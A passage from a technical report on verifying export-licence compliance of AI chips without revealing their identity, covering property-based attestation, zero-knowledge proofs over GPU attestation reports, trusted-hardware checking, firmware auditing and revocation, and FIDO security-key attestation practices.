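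Poritz and colleagues proposed a verification proxy that receives the ordinary attestation report, looks up the configuration in a set of signed certificates, and passes on only the properties listed there. The proxy can run on a separate computer or in an isolated part of the machine under inspection, and the verifier uses ordinary attestation to check the proxy's own software. This could probably work with today's AI chips, because they would keep sending the same reports. But the machine's owner has to trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret, and the verifier has to trust it to report the properties accurately.

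### A certificate for each configuration

*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) replaced the proxy with a zero-knowledge proof. A certifier examines configurations in advance, issues a certificate for each one that has the property, and then has no further role. The protocol represents the configuration as a number *m* and the property as a number *p*.

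1. **Certifying.** The certifier publishes *n*, the product of two large primes that it keeps secret, and four other numbers, *R*, *T*, *S* and *Z*. For each acceptable pair it picks a random prime *e* and a random *v*, then calculates *A* so that *A*^*e* · *R*^*m* · *T*^*p* · *S*^*v* leaves the same remainder as *Z* after division by *n*. Finding *A* means taking an *e*-th root, which nobody knows how to do without the two primes. The numbers (*A*, *e*, *v*) are the certificate.
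2. **Committing.** The chip picks a random *r* and calculates the commitment *C* = *g*^*m* · *h*^*r*. It signs *C* and the verifier's nonce, where an ordinary attestation would contain *m* itself, and gives *r* to the host computer.
3. **Proving.** The host picks a random *w*, multiplies *A* by *S*^*w* and subtracts *we* from *v*. The certificate looks new but still satisfies the equation. The host then proves that it knows numbers that fit both the certificate and the commitment, with the same *m* in each. It does this with one response that passes two checks, as a TPM does for its pseudonyms.

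The verifier checks the chip's signature and the proof. It learns that the chip has some configuration that the certifier approved for property *p*, but not which one. With the paper's key lengths, the verifier receives about 1.3 kilobytes in total.

The earlier example, which uses remainders after division by 23, shows how the commitment hides the configuration *m*. Let *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. If *m* = 5 and *r* = 4, the commitment is 2^5 · 3^4, which leaves a remainder of 16. Configuration 6 with *r* = 8 also gives 16, and so does every other configuration with a suitable *r*, so the commitment reveals nothing about the configuration. With real key sizes, the host still can't switch to another configuration later, because it would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find the matching *r*.

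A certified configuration may later prove faulty, so the host also has to show that its configuration is not on a revocation list. Suppose the list contains configuration 9. Both sides divide *C* by 2^9, which gives 18. If the chip's configuration were 9, the result would be *h*^*r* = 3^4, which reduces to 12. The host proves that the two numbers differ without revealing *m* or *r*, using a method much like EPID's proof that a key did not make a listed signature. The certifier doesn't take part in this check, and the host and verifier can agree on their own revocation list.

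The protocol leaves the chip's identity to other methods, such as direct anonymous attestation. Like anonymous signatures, it protects privacy only if the host is honest, because the host knows *m*.

### An agreed list without a certifier

*Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a method for two parties who have no certifier they both trust. They instead agree on a list of acceptable configurations, and the chip proves that its configuration is on the list.

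The chip makes and signs the same commitment as before. For every configuration on the list, both sides divide *C* by *g* raised to that configuration. With the list 5, 6 and 9, and *C* = 16, the results are 12, 6 and 18. The host treats these as three public keys. It knows that 12 = 3^4, so it has the secret key, 4, for the first one. If the chip's configuration were not on the list, the host would not know the secret key for any of them. (With numbers this small it could work them all out.)

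The host then makes a ring signature, which shows that the signer has the secret key for one of several public keys without showing which. Anyone can fabricate a Schnorr proof by choosing the challenge in advance, and the host does this for every key except its own. But all the challenges have to add up to a hash that the host can't predict, so it can't choose the remaining challenge and needs a real secret key to answer it.

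Each entry on the list adds one number to the ring signature but no work for the chip. A short list gives little privacy, since a verifier who knows there are 12 possible versions can guess correctly one time in 12, or more often if most chips run the newest version. By asking repeatedly, first about six of the versions, then about three, and so on, a verifier could identify any of the 12 in at most four questions. Chen and colleagues therefore advise the prover to refuse lists that are too short and to guard against a series of overlapping ones. For AI chips, the simplest rule would be to fix one public list and let operators refuse any other.

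### Twelve versions and one limit

Suppose the licence for the 10,000 exported chips requires each chip to run one of 12 approved firmware versions with a cap on the speed of its links to other chips. If the operator can switch the cap on or off, there are 24 possible configurations, and the certifier issues certificates for the 12 that comply. Each chip combines the measurements of its firmware and settings into one number, commits to it, and signs the commitment. The overseer learns that the chip runs an approved version with the cap on.

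The chip has to measure the setting separately from the firmware, because the same firmware version can run with the cap on or off. NVIDIA's network cards already do something similar. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the firmware's version number and a hash of its configuration as separate measurements.

Memory repairs complicate this, because they change some of an H100's 64 measurement records. If the committed number covered all 64, and each version occurred with 1,000 different patterns of repairs, the certifier would have to approve 12,000 configurations. The 2006 protocol would then need more certificates but not larger proofs. The 2008 ring signature would grow to about 384 kilobytes if each number took 32 bytes. A better design would have the chip commit only to the records that are relevant to the rule.

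Neither protocol works on a chip that can sign only its measurements. Chen and colleagues noted in 2008 that TPMs had no command to create and sign a commitment to a stored configuration, although a firmware change could add one. An AI chip would probably need a similar change.

A proof also describes the chip only at the moment of the check, so an operator could load approved firmware for the check and replace it afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to show that firmware stays in place, including a hardware counter that records every swap, checks at random times with a short deadline, and electricity meters that show whether the chip has run continuously.

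### Who decides that a version has the property

The cryptography shows that a certifier approved the configuration. Confidence that the cap works depends on how well the certifier examined it. Chen and colleagues expected certifiers to accept liability for deliberate misconduct but not for weaknesses they had missed.

The manufacturer knows its firmware best, but it can make mistakes with the limits it builds into its chips. NVIDIA designed the RTX 3060, a gaming GPU, to slow down when mining cryptocurrency. In 2021 the company accidentally released a driver containing development code that removed this limit in some configurations. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains that the protection relied on signature checks, and NVIDIA had signed the driver. A rule that accepted anything with the manufacturer's signature would have accepted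 this driver. A certifier who tested each version could have caught the error.

An outside reviewer is another option. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a scheme called SAFE in which security firms examine a device's firmware and publish a short report. According to Microsoft, AMD was among the first companies to prototype such a report, for its MI300X GPU. But NCC Group, a firm that carries out these reviews, cautions that a report shows only that a review was done using a standard approach. An overseer would also need to know that the cap works and that operators can't get around it.

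The host state may want its own certifier. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested that consumers and film companies could each define the properties they wanted, and that a government authority could certify that a configuration obeyed privacy law. For AI chips, the exporting state's certifier could vouch for the cap, and the host state's certifier could vouch that the firmware had no remote off switch. A chip could prove both statements about the same commitment. But either state could then block a firmware update, including an urgent security fix, by withholding its certificate.

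### Properties of AI workloads

More recent work applies property-based attestation to AI workloads. PAL*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, produces signed evidence about training, testing and using large language models. It runs in a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), with an H100 attached. A company could use it to show a regulator that it had fine-tuned a particular model on a particular dataset, without handing over either.

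The software hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation. Intel's hardware then signs a report that covers the hashes, the name of the operation and a challenge. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

Large datasets are difficult to hash because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on a disk that the operator controls, and training reads the records in random order. The operator could change a record after the whole dataset was hashed but before training read it, so PAL*M hashes each record as it is read. It converts each hash to a number and multiplies the numbers together. If three records gave 3, 5 and 7, their product would leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, whatever the order. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the operator can't swap two records unnoticed. The method works only if training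 reads every record exactly once.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead at under 11% for common operations, although their detailed results go slightly above that. These are the figures with datasets on disk, as a share of total running time:

| Operation | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Training a small model (GPT-2) | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.4–2.3% |
| Compressing a model's weights | 4.8% (no dataset) |
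| Testing on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.7–11.2% |
| Chat session with 50 questions | 3.8–11.4% |
| Single question | 46–66% |
| Preparing a dataset | 38% |

Answering a single question is slow because the software has to hash the entire model first. With Llama 3.1 8B, an answer that normally took 15 seconds took 43. A longer session spreads that delay over many questions.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and confirmed that it was secure against an attacker who controls the host's software and the network. They assumed the hardware was sound and excluded physical attacks, including attaching devices to the memory bus and swapping GPUs. TEE.fail was a physical attack of this kind, and an operator under inspection would be well placed to repeat it.

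PAL*M attests workloads and does not show whether a chip complies with an export licence. It also does not hide the chip, because the verifier receives the GPU's ordinary attestation token along with the hashes. The hashes do not reveal a secret dataset, but a verifier with a copy of a public dataset could recognise it from its hash. The 2006 and 2008 protocols offer stronger privacy because they conceal the hash too.

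### Auditing secret source code

A certifier usually has to see the firmware's source code to judge what it does, and manufacturers may refuse to show it to a foreign reviewer. The 2008 protocol doesn't avoid this problem because, as Imamura points out, somebody still has to inspect each configuration before the two parties can agree that it belongs on the list.

Imamura's proposal, *Attestable Audit*, replaces the human certifier with two programs that run in protected hardware. The developer gives both programs the secret source code. The first, based on an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the code and signs a certificate linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. The second runs automated tests on the source and signs a certificate linking the same hash to the results. The compiling and testing programs must be public so that anyone can check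 what they do.

When a machine later attests, the verifier checks that its measurement matches the first certificate and that both certificates list the same source and build settings. The verifier can then conclude, without seeing the code, that the running program came from code that produced those test results. For chip firmware, the two certificates could cover every chip running the same version.

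Imamura built a prototype of the auditing program on Intel SGX. It checks Python scripts for syntax errors and common security mistakes, then produces a signed report. This shows that the hardware can issue such a certificate, but testing whether GPU firmware enforces a cap would be much harder. Audit results also vary in strength. A formal proof can establish that code meets a specification, while a test on random inputs shows only that nothing went wrong on the inputs tried.

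Developers could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura recommends that the party relying on the result specify the audit in advance. An overseer could name the tests, their settings and the property that counts as a pass. That would stop a manufacturer from choosing an easy test, but the manufacturer could still keep changing the code until a flawed version passed. Requiring the auditing program to log every attempt publicly would at least reveal how many attempts failed before one passed.

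*Attestable Audit* keeps the source code secret but shows the verifier the measurement of the running program, so an overseer would still know which version each chip ran. A certifier could hide the version too by accepting the audit result and issuing a certificate of the 2006 kind for the measurement.

### When an approved version proves flawed

Suppose that in June a researcher discovers that version 7 of the firmware lets operators exceed the cap while the setting still reads as on. An overseer with an archive of exact measurements can find that 2,500 chips ran version 7 between February and April. It can then ask what those chips were doing at the time.

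An overseer whose archive records only "compliant" can't tell which chips ran version 7, because each of the 10,000 chips could have run any of the 12 approved versions. The certifier can revoke version 7 in June, but chips that have already been updated will pass the new check, and their earlier reports will look the same as every other chip's. This is a substantial loss because researchers often find flaws long after a version's release.

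Exact records have limits too. If the flaw in version 7 also allowed false measurements, a chip that reported version 8 might have been running version 7. Thieves could also search an archive of measurements for chips that still run a vulnerable version.

The commitments from the 2006 protocol can serve as records that an overseer can recheck. The overseer stores each signed commitment with its date, and the operator stores the matching *m* and *r*. If 10,000 chips each attest once a day, they produce 3.65 million records a year. At 32 bytes per number, the operator would need about 230 megabytes to store that year's *m* and *r* values.

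When version 7 turns out to be flawed, the operator can run the revocation check on the old commitments, because the check needs only *C*, *m* and *r*. For each record, the operator proves that the configuration was not version 7. If one proof took 10 milliseconds, like EPID's, a year of records would take a single processor about ten hours. The overseer would learn which records came from version 7, and only that the others came from one of the other 11 versions.

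Privacy would shrink with each flaw discovered. After a second flaw, the remaining records would have ten possible versions, and an overseer free to ask about any version could work through the list until it knew which version each record contained. Operators could insist that the overseer ask only about versions the certifier had publicly revoked. The checks also weaken the commitments' long-term secrecy. A commitment alone would hide the configuration even from a quantum computer, but the revocation check includes another number calculated from *r*. A quantum computer could recover *r* from that number and then test which configuration fits the commitment.

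If the overseer needs more detail about a suspicious record, it can ask the operator to open the commitment by revealing *m* and *r*. The operator can't substitute a different configuration. But if *m* combines the firmware with all the settings, opening the commitment discloses all of them, which may be more than the investigation requires. Separate commitments for the firmware version and for each group of settings would let the operator open only the relevant one.

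An operator with something to hide might claim to have lost *r*. The overseer could treat a missing value as a violation, but this would punish honest operators whose disks had failed. Alternatively, the chip could encrypt its configuration for a third party. Sadeghi and Stüble describe an early version for online banking, in which a court could decrypt a customer's configuration after a dispute to check whether the customer had used the right software. They objected that the bank could not check anything at the time of the transaction. A property proof would remove that objection, provided the chip also proved that the encrypted configuration matched the one in its commitment.

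The third party could then open records without the operator's help, which brings the same risks as an opening key for anonymous signatures, even if several bodies share the decryption key. The operator would also lose control over how long the records stay readable. When only the operator holds *r*, it can delete the value at the end of an agreed period, and no one can open the old commitment after that. But it can't delete an encrypted copy of *r* that the overseer has kept.

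## Zero-knowledge proofs over existing attestation certificates

Anonymous signatures and property certificates both require operations that current AI chips may not support, such as signing a commitment. Another approach requires no changes to the chip. The chip produces its ordinary, identifying report but sends it only to the operator's computer. That computer then proves to the overseer, in zero knowledge, that it holds a valid report from a genuine chip that obeys the rule. All the new cryptography would run on ordinary processors, so the method could add privacy to chips that companies have already bought.

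### What the operator proves

A general-purpose zero-knowledge proof shows that an agreed calculation gives the answer "yes" on data that the verifier cannot see. Both sides know the public inputs. Only the prover knows the rest, which cryptographers call the witness. For the 10,000 exported chips, with their 12 approved firmware versions and their cap on link speed, the public inputs might be:

- NVIDIA's root key
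- the overseer's nonce and the date
- the approved measurements
- the current revocation list
- a hash that represents the list of exported chips

The witness would contain the chip's certificates, its signed report with all 64 measurement records, and its place on the export list. The operator proves that it knows a witness for which all of these statements are true:

1. Each certificate has a valid signature from the key above it, up to NVIDIA's root key.
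2. The key in the lowest certificate signed the report.
3. The report contains the overseer's nonce.
4. On the given date, every certificate was in force and none was on the revocation list.
5. The measurements match an approved version with the cap switched on.
6. The chip is on the export list.

The last condition is needed because a chip gets its identity certificate at the factory, when the manufacturer probably does not know the export licence. The manufacturer could publish a Merkle tree's top hash instead of the list. To build the tree, it hashes the chips' identifiers in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. With 10,000 chips this takes 14 rounds, so the operator can prove that a chip is on the list by recomputing 14 hashes inside the proof. *Proof of Cloud* suggests the same technique for showing that a machine belongs to an approved cloud provider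 without revealing its certificates, which often encode the region. Nobody has built that version, and according to the paper, the main difficulty is likely to be persuading providers to publish their lists. For chips, an exporting state could make publication a condition of the licence.

Counting chips is harder than with anonymous signatures, because an operator could prove all six statements twice about one chip and have it counted twice. The pseudonyms in the earlier census require a chip that can use its secret key in new ways, and existing chips may only use theirs for standard signatures. The operator could instead create a pseudonym by hashing the chip's identifier with the basename, but the manufacturer knows every identifier and could quickly match all 10,000 hashes to their chips.

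A single proof covering all the reports might solve this. The operator would sort the reports by identifier and prove that each identifier is larger than the one before, which shows that no chip appears twice. The overseer would learn only the total. This would not detect two operators lending each other chips, since each would make a separate proof. No proof of this kind is known to exist for GPUs.

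### How Google proves an ordinary signature

*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) describes a system that Google developed for digital driving licences. A phone can use it to prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing anything else on the licence. The system had to work under much the same constraint that an overseer of existing chips faces, because the licence issuers' signing hardware and the security chips in phones support only RSA or ECDSA signatures.

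Their system expresses the signature check as layers of arithmetic, in which every value is a sum of products of values in the layer below. The sumcheck method lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding up the terms itself. For example, the prover might claim that the sum of 3*ab* + 2*a* + 5 over the four cases where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23.

The prover first adds the formula's values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 and sends the result, 7*a* + 10. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, which are 10 and 17, add up to a number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. It then picks a random value for *a*, say 6, where the expression leaves a remainder of 6. The prover now substitutes *a* = 6 into the original formula and sends the result, 18*b* + 17. The verifier checks that the values at *b* = 0 and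 *b* = 1, which are 17 and 35, add up to a number that also leaves 6. Finally, the verifier picks *b* = 2 and evaluates the original formula once, at *a* = 6 and *b* = 2. Both the formula and the prover's last expression leave 7.

A prover who lied about the total would have to send a false expression at some step, and two different straight lines agree at at most one of the 23 possible values. Real systems use far more values. With 20 variables, the sum would have about a million terms, but the verifier would need only 20 rounds.

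Sumcheck alone hides nothing, so the prover sends commitments to its answers, and a second method, Ligero, proves that the committed answers would pass sumcheck's checks. The combination relies only on hash functions, so a future quantum computer probably could not extract a chip's identity from an old proof, though it could forge the underlying ECDSA signatures.

Most proof systems are slow with ECDSA signatures because they work in a different number system from P-256, the elliptic curve these signatures commonly use. Emulating P-256 arithmetic in that other system takes 40 to 100 times as many operations. Frigo and shelat built a proof system that works in P-256's own number system. They prove the SHA-256 hashing separately, in a number system suited to bits, and add a check that both proofs use the same hidden data.

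### Proofs about Intel processors

Blockchain developers have already built proofs about hardware attestation, mainly to save money. The Ethereum blockchain charges for every calculation in units called gas, and checking an Intel report directly costs about 4 million gas. Automata Network's *Automata DCAP Attestation* puts the cost of checking a proof instead at 300,000 gas. The company lists more than 20 blockchains that use its library.

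These systems run an ordinary verification program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that a given program ran correctly and produced a given output. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* describes a version in which the program checks the certificate chain, the signatures and Intel's data on the security of the platform. The developers then convert the result into a Groth16 proof, which is only a few hundred bytes long.

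An overseer would have to change what the program reveals. datachainlab's *zkDCAP*, another verifier for Intel reports, omits the processor's certificate from its output but includes the software's measurement and a code for the type of platform. A program for chip oversight could output only the verdict. The operator would also have to run the prover itself, because using a hosted proving service means sending it the identifying report. Automata's figures for one zkVM, RISC Zero, come from such a service.

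### Proving times

Crescent is another system for existing digital credentials. According to *Vega Low Latency Zero Knowledge Proofs over Existing Credentials* (2026), it produces compact proofs but requires large files of proving data. eid-privacy's *Crescent Longfellow Showdown* (2025) reports that it is usable only because it does most of the work once per credential, in advance. This table compares the published times:

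| What the system proves | Source | Hardware | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ECDSA signature | Frigo and shelat | One core of a Xeon 8581C server | 59 ms | 6 ms |
| Three ECDSA signatures | Frigo and shelat | Same | 110 ms | 15 ms |
| Driving licence of up to 2,231 bytes | Frigo and shelat | Same | 1.15 s | 0.52 s |
| The same licence | Frigo and shelat | Pixel 6 Pro phone | 1.17 s | 0.68 s |
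| Driving licence, advance work only | eid-privacy | Xeon W-2133 workstation | 140 s | Not applicable |
| Intel report, RISC Zero | Automata Network | Hosted service | 2–5 min | "Instant" |
| Intel report, SP1 zkVM | Automata Network | Not given | Under 2 min | "Instant" |

The signature times exclude hashing and reading the document, which account for most of the work on a real licence. Frigo and shelat give a proof size only for a simplified 183-byte credential. That proof was 291 kilobytes and took 332 milliseconds of server time. If proofs about AI chips were that size, one from each of the 10,000 chips would total about 2.9 gigabytes.

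None of these results covers a GPU's certificate chain. Automata Network lists the H100 among the hardware it supports, but the proof software it documents verifies Intel reports. Proofs for NVIDIA's chips would also need new circuits, which describe the calculation being proved. Frigo and shelat wrote circuits for the SHA-256 hash and the P-256 signature curve, but *Confidential compute attestation overview*, a guide from the cloud company io.net, describes GPU measurements as SHA-384 hashes. Chips that use the longer hash usually sign with a larger curve too.

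The certificates' format is another obstacle, because a proof has to locate each field without revealing its position. In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues cite Cinderella, a 2016 system for the certificates that websites use. Its circuit for a real certificate chain had 3 million equations, and they estimate that proving it would take one to two minutes with more recent methods.

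A rough estimate of proving time for the H100 is still possible. If the licence covers one chip model, the operator can reveal the upper certificates, which many chips share. That leaves three signatures to hide: those on the identity certificate, the attestation key's certificate and the report. Google's system proves three signatures in a tenth of a second and a hash of 2 kilobytes in 286 milliseconds, but the H100's measurements alone fill 3 kilobytes. With equally efficient circuits, a complete proof might take a few seconds. At five seconds per proof, one processor core could complete a monthly check of 10,000 chips in 14 hours. At five minutes per proof, the slow end of Automata's range, the same check would take one prover 35 days.

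Doing some of the work in advance could speed this up, but only for the certificates, because the report changes with every nonce. If preparation took 140 seconds per chip, as with Crescent, one workstation would need 16 days for the whole batch. It would have to repeat some of that work after every firmware update, when the chips get new attestation keys.

The operator's revocation queries would still identify each chip to NVIDIA, unless NVIDIA published a complete list of revoked certificates.

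### Letting trusted hardware do the checking

Russinovich and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation, called a Confidential Computing Proof. A program inside protected hardware reads the secret evidence, checks it against the rule and has the processor sign the verdict. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the right program ran. The design resembles the verification proxy that Poritz and colleagues proposed in 2004, but cloud providers now rent out the necessary hardware.

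Protected hardware runs ordinary software with less than 10% overhead, according to Russinovich and colleagues, while zero-knowledge proofs require several orders of magnitude more computation than the calculation itself. The hardware's signed reports are also small. Compressed, they are about 2,355 bytes on Intel's SGX and 640 bytes on AMD's equivalent, and a laptop can verify them in 27 and 13 milliseconds respectively. If checking a GPU report took as long as checking the Intel one, a single protected server could check all 10,000 reports in under five minutes. It could also count the distinct identifiers and sign a single statement that 9,700 exported chips comply.

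The protected program can also combine secrets from several parties. NVIDIA could supply a confidential list of stolen chips and the operator its reports, without either seeing the other's data. With a zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, whoever computes the proof has to see the whole witness. Imamura chose a protected program for auditing source code because he considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for heavy work such as compiling software or testing it on random inputs.

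The disadvantage is that the overseer has to trust a second piece of hardware. Anyone who stole the checking processor's attestation key could sign any verdict about any number of chips, and researchers have extracted such keys. Russinovich and colleagues note that an undetected bit flip, from overheating for example, could also make the processor sign a false verdict, whereas the same error in a zero-knowledge prover would produce a proof that fails verification.

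The signature also identifies the processor that did the checking. This is a serious problem when the processor is in a person's own phone, but it matters less here because one server, hosted by a neutral company, could check every chip. For a rule as simple as the six conditions above, an overseer could reasonably start with protected hardware at a neutral host and move to zero-knowledge proofs once someone has written efficient circuits for GPUs.

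### What the overseer still has to trust

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove claims about a certificate's contents to the overseer without showing the certificate. The proof still depends on every assumption that made the original report trustworthy.

The scheme depends most on NVIDIA's certification keys staying secret. Anyone who obtained them could certify a chip that doesn't exist, and a zero-knowledge proof about that certificate would still be valid. The export list offers some protection, because the fake chip would also have to appear on it. Each chip's own key must also stay secret, because anyone who had it could produce valid proofs without the chip.

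The measurements also have to be true and complete. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed the danger of settings that affect a program's behaviour but are missing from its measurement. If a chip's measurements left out the setting for the link-speed cap, no proof about those measurements could show that the cap was on.

The rule itself can be too weak. In an audit, OpenZeppelin (2025), a blockchain security company, describes software that compares an Intel report's measurements with a trusted list only if an administrator has turned that check on. With the check off, a valid result would show that the hardware was genuine but not which program it was running.

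Mistakes in the proof program are especially dangerous because the overseer never sees the data. If the circuit omitted the third condition, on the nonce, an operator could base valid proofs on old reports. Russinovich and colleagues include the special compilers and handwritten circuits in what a verifier has to trust. Independent review reduces the risk, and the security firm Quantstamp has audited datachainlab's program.

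Some proof systems require a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the system's public parameters from secret random numbers and then has to delete the numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit, so an overseer who changed the circuit would have to repeat the procedure. Several states could generate the numbers jointly, and the setup would then be secure if at least one of them was honest. Google's system needs no trusted setup. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs, so two governments might have to agree on a proof system before either would accept the other's results.

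### A valid proof and a false conclusion

Suppose that on 1 June NVIDIA withdraws approval of firmware version 7, the flawed version in the earlier example. One operator still runs version 7 and has kept the list of approved measurements that NVIDIA signed in May. The proof program is wrongly designed to treat the list as part of the hidden witness and check only NVIDIA's signature on it.

In July the operator asks a chip for a report with the overseer's new nonce, then proves that the report is genuine and that its measurements match a list signed by NVIDIA. The proof is valid, but the overseer would be wrong to conclude that the chip runs approved firmware. Making the list a public input, as in the six conditions above, would prevent this mistake because the overseer would choose the list.

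datachainlab's *zkDCAP* addresses the same danger. A program inside a zkVM has no reliable clock, so a prover could supply an old date along with expired security data. The zkDCAP program therefore outputs the period in which all the data is valid, and the verifier compares that period with its own clock. Intel's service can also supply older security assessments, commonly up to 12 months out of date, that might still rate a vulnerable processor as current. The program outputs the assessment's number so that the verifier can reject an old one.

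An overseer can also conclude too much from a valid proof. Gloria Z points out that a machine can run an undeclared virtual machine beside an approved one. The approved one would attest correctly without revealing the other. By her rough estimate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that diverted 1% of its computing power in this way would take about 100 days to perform 10^24 operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty.

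### Hardware that outsiders cannot inspect

In June 2026 Gloria Z argued that the biggest problem with using protected hardware for AI governance is auditability. Outsiders can inspect open-source software and rebuild it to confirm that it matches the running version, but they cannot do this with a chip because its design, supply chain and manufacture are closed to them. If an auditor were given access to the factory, everyone else would still have to trust the auditor.

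Outsiders can find out little about the H100, for example. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors inside the GPU performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the company's patents named the other. They also scanned the control registers that remain visible to the host computer in confidential mode. Of about 4 million locations, 1,042 returned data, and no public document explains what each register does. A host state that feared a back door could not rule one out, although none of this is evidence that one exists.

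Open designs would help. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects that produce them, and some Chromebooks already contain open security chips. However, fabrication and the origin of the keys remain opaque, and a manufacturer that generates a chip's secret key could keep a copy.

*Physically unclonable functions* might remove that last worry. They derive a key from tiny random variations in the silicon, so the manufacturer doesn't have to supply one. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests inspecting each chip and then recording its public key in a public register, which verifiers could consult instead of trusting the manufacturer's certificate. This approach would require new chips, so it could not help with chips already sold.

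How much this matters depends on who is checking. An American export authority probably trusts NVIDIA far more than it trusts a foreign data centre, and could accept the remaining risk. In a treaty between rival states, one side would rely on hardware from a company under the other's jurisdiction, and a zero-knowledge proof would give that side no extra reason to believe the hardware's reports.

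## Security keys, phones and browsers

Many consumer devices can already prove to websites and apps that they are genuine without revealing which device they are. Most do this with shared keys or a trusted intermediary instead of anonymous signatures.

### Security keys that share a certificate

A security key is a small device, often a USB stick, that logs its owner in to websites. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies these devices. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes WebAuthn, the standard that lets websites use them. When someone registers a device with a site, the device generates a new key pair for that site alone, so two sites can't recognise a user by comparing public keys.

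Some sites also want to know the device's model. A bank, for example, might accept only models that resist tampering. To prove its model, the device signs the new public key and the site's challenge with an attestation key installed at the factory, and attaches the attestation key's certificate. If each device had its own certificate, sites could still recognise the user.

The usual solution is for devices of the same or a similar model to share one attestation key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) calls this basic or batch attestation. FIDO requires at least 100,000 devices per certificate. If a key leaks, the damage is limited to one batch, unlike with the single shared key that TPM designers avoided.

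The size of a batch is a compromise between privacy and security. Ackermann (2019), in *Attestation privacy advice creates large scale security risks*, objected to a passage in the draft standard that let a manufacturer put the same key in everything it sold. If it had sold ten million devices, one stolen key would force it to revoke all ten million. Lindemann (2019) agreed that batches need an upper limit, perhaps a few million, because a key shared by more devices is a more attractive target. Suppose each device has a one-in-a-million chance each year of having its key stolen. A batch of 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of being compromised each year, while a batch of ten million would almost certainly be compromised.

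Lundberg thought the danger was more limited, because people register devices rarely and a stolen attestation key matters only to sites that require certified models. But in *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, Bindel, Gama and colleagues formally analysed the attestation methods and concluded that they balance security, privacy and revocation poorly. They proposed a new method that can revoke a single device.

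Some manufacturers have also broken the batch rule. According to Chromium's *Security Keys*, the policy page for Google's Chrome browser, older models of the KEY-ID FIDO U2F, the HyperFIDO K5 and the HyperFIDO Mini had a unique certificate in every device. Since version 67, Chrome has removed those certificates before they reach a website, which it can do because it sits between the device and the site. An operator's server sits between an AI chip and the overseer in the same way, and could check that the certificates from different chips are identical.

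### Why WebAuthn dropped anonymous attestation

Early versions of WebAuthn also included ECDAA, an elliptic-curve form of direct anonymous attestation. Each device has its own secret key, so a manufacturer can revoke one device without revoking its whole batch. Lindemann, who edited the ECDAA specification, considered this a better combination of privacy and security than batch attestation. Four of the six cryptographers who repaired the TPM 2.0 commands also worked on the specification. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) leaves out the basename so that attestations are as hard to link across sites as login keys. An overseer therefore couldn't use this version for a census based on pseudonyms.

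Hardly anyone seems to have implemented ECDAA. In April 2020, de Water (2020, *Remove ECDAA?*) reported finding no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, or in FIDO's database of devices. A security company had warned developers in 2018 not to implement it yet, and he found no sign that anyone had addressed the company's concerns. Jones (2020) replied that the working group had already decided not to register the algorithm identifier that ECDAA needed, so it was "already unusable". A month later, a Google engineer deleted ECDAA from the draft (Langley 2020, *Remove mentions of ECDAA*).

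FIDO kept the algorithm, publishing it as a proposed standard in May 2022, and FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Registry of Predefined Values* (2026) still lists it as optional. The third version of WebAuthn, which W3C approved in August 2026, does not include it. That version does include the "attestation CA", a new name for the privacy certification authority that direct anonymous attestation was supposed to replace.

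Device makers and browsers each had little reason to support ECDAA while the other didn't, and batch attestation was good enough for most sites, so the episode doesn't show that the cryptography failed. An exporting state could break this kind of deadlock for AI chips by making anonymous attestation a licence condition. It would still need to answer the security objections first, and it would have no version already tested on millions of devices to build on.

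### Identifying devices for employers

The next version of WebAuthn added an option that does identify devices. W3C TAG's *Web Authentication Level 2* (2020), a request for technical review, lists this "enterprise" setting among the changes. An employer that gives its staff security keys can use the setting to reject any other device. The attestation certificate may contain a serial number that survives a factory reset, which W3C forbids in ordinary attestations. SecurityInfoWatch's *HID Introduces Enterprise Attestation to Strengthen Passkey Device Trust* reports that HID, a maker of smart cards, now offers the feature across its range.

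The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2025) requires manufacturers to leave enterprise attestation out of consumer devices or disable it so that only the manufacturer or its delegates can turn it on. In one mode, an enterprise device holds a list of the sites that may identify it. Every site on the list must belong to the customer or to a company that processes data on the customer's behalf. Only the manufacturer or its delegates can change the list, so an employer can't add other websites to track its staff.

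An AI chip could hold a similar list. The chip might identify itself to its operator and to a joint inspection body, and attest anonymously to everyone else. The firmware could require both the exporting state and the host state to sign any change to the list. The manufacturer would be a poor choice to control the list, because its government could order the company to add a name.

### Android's move away from factory keys

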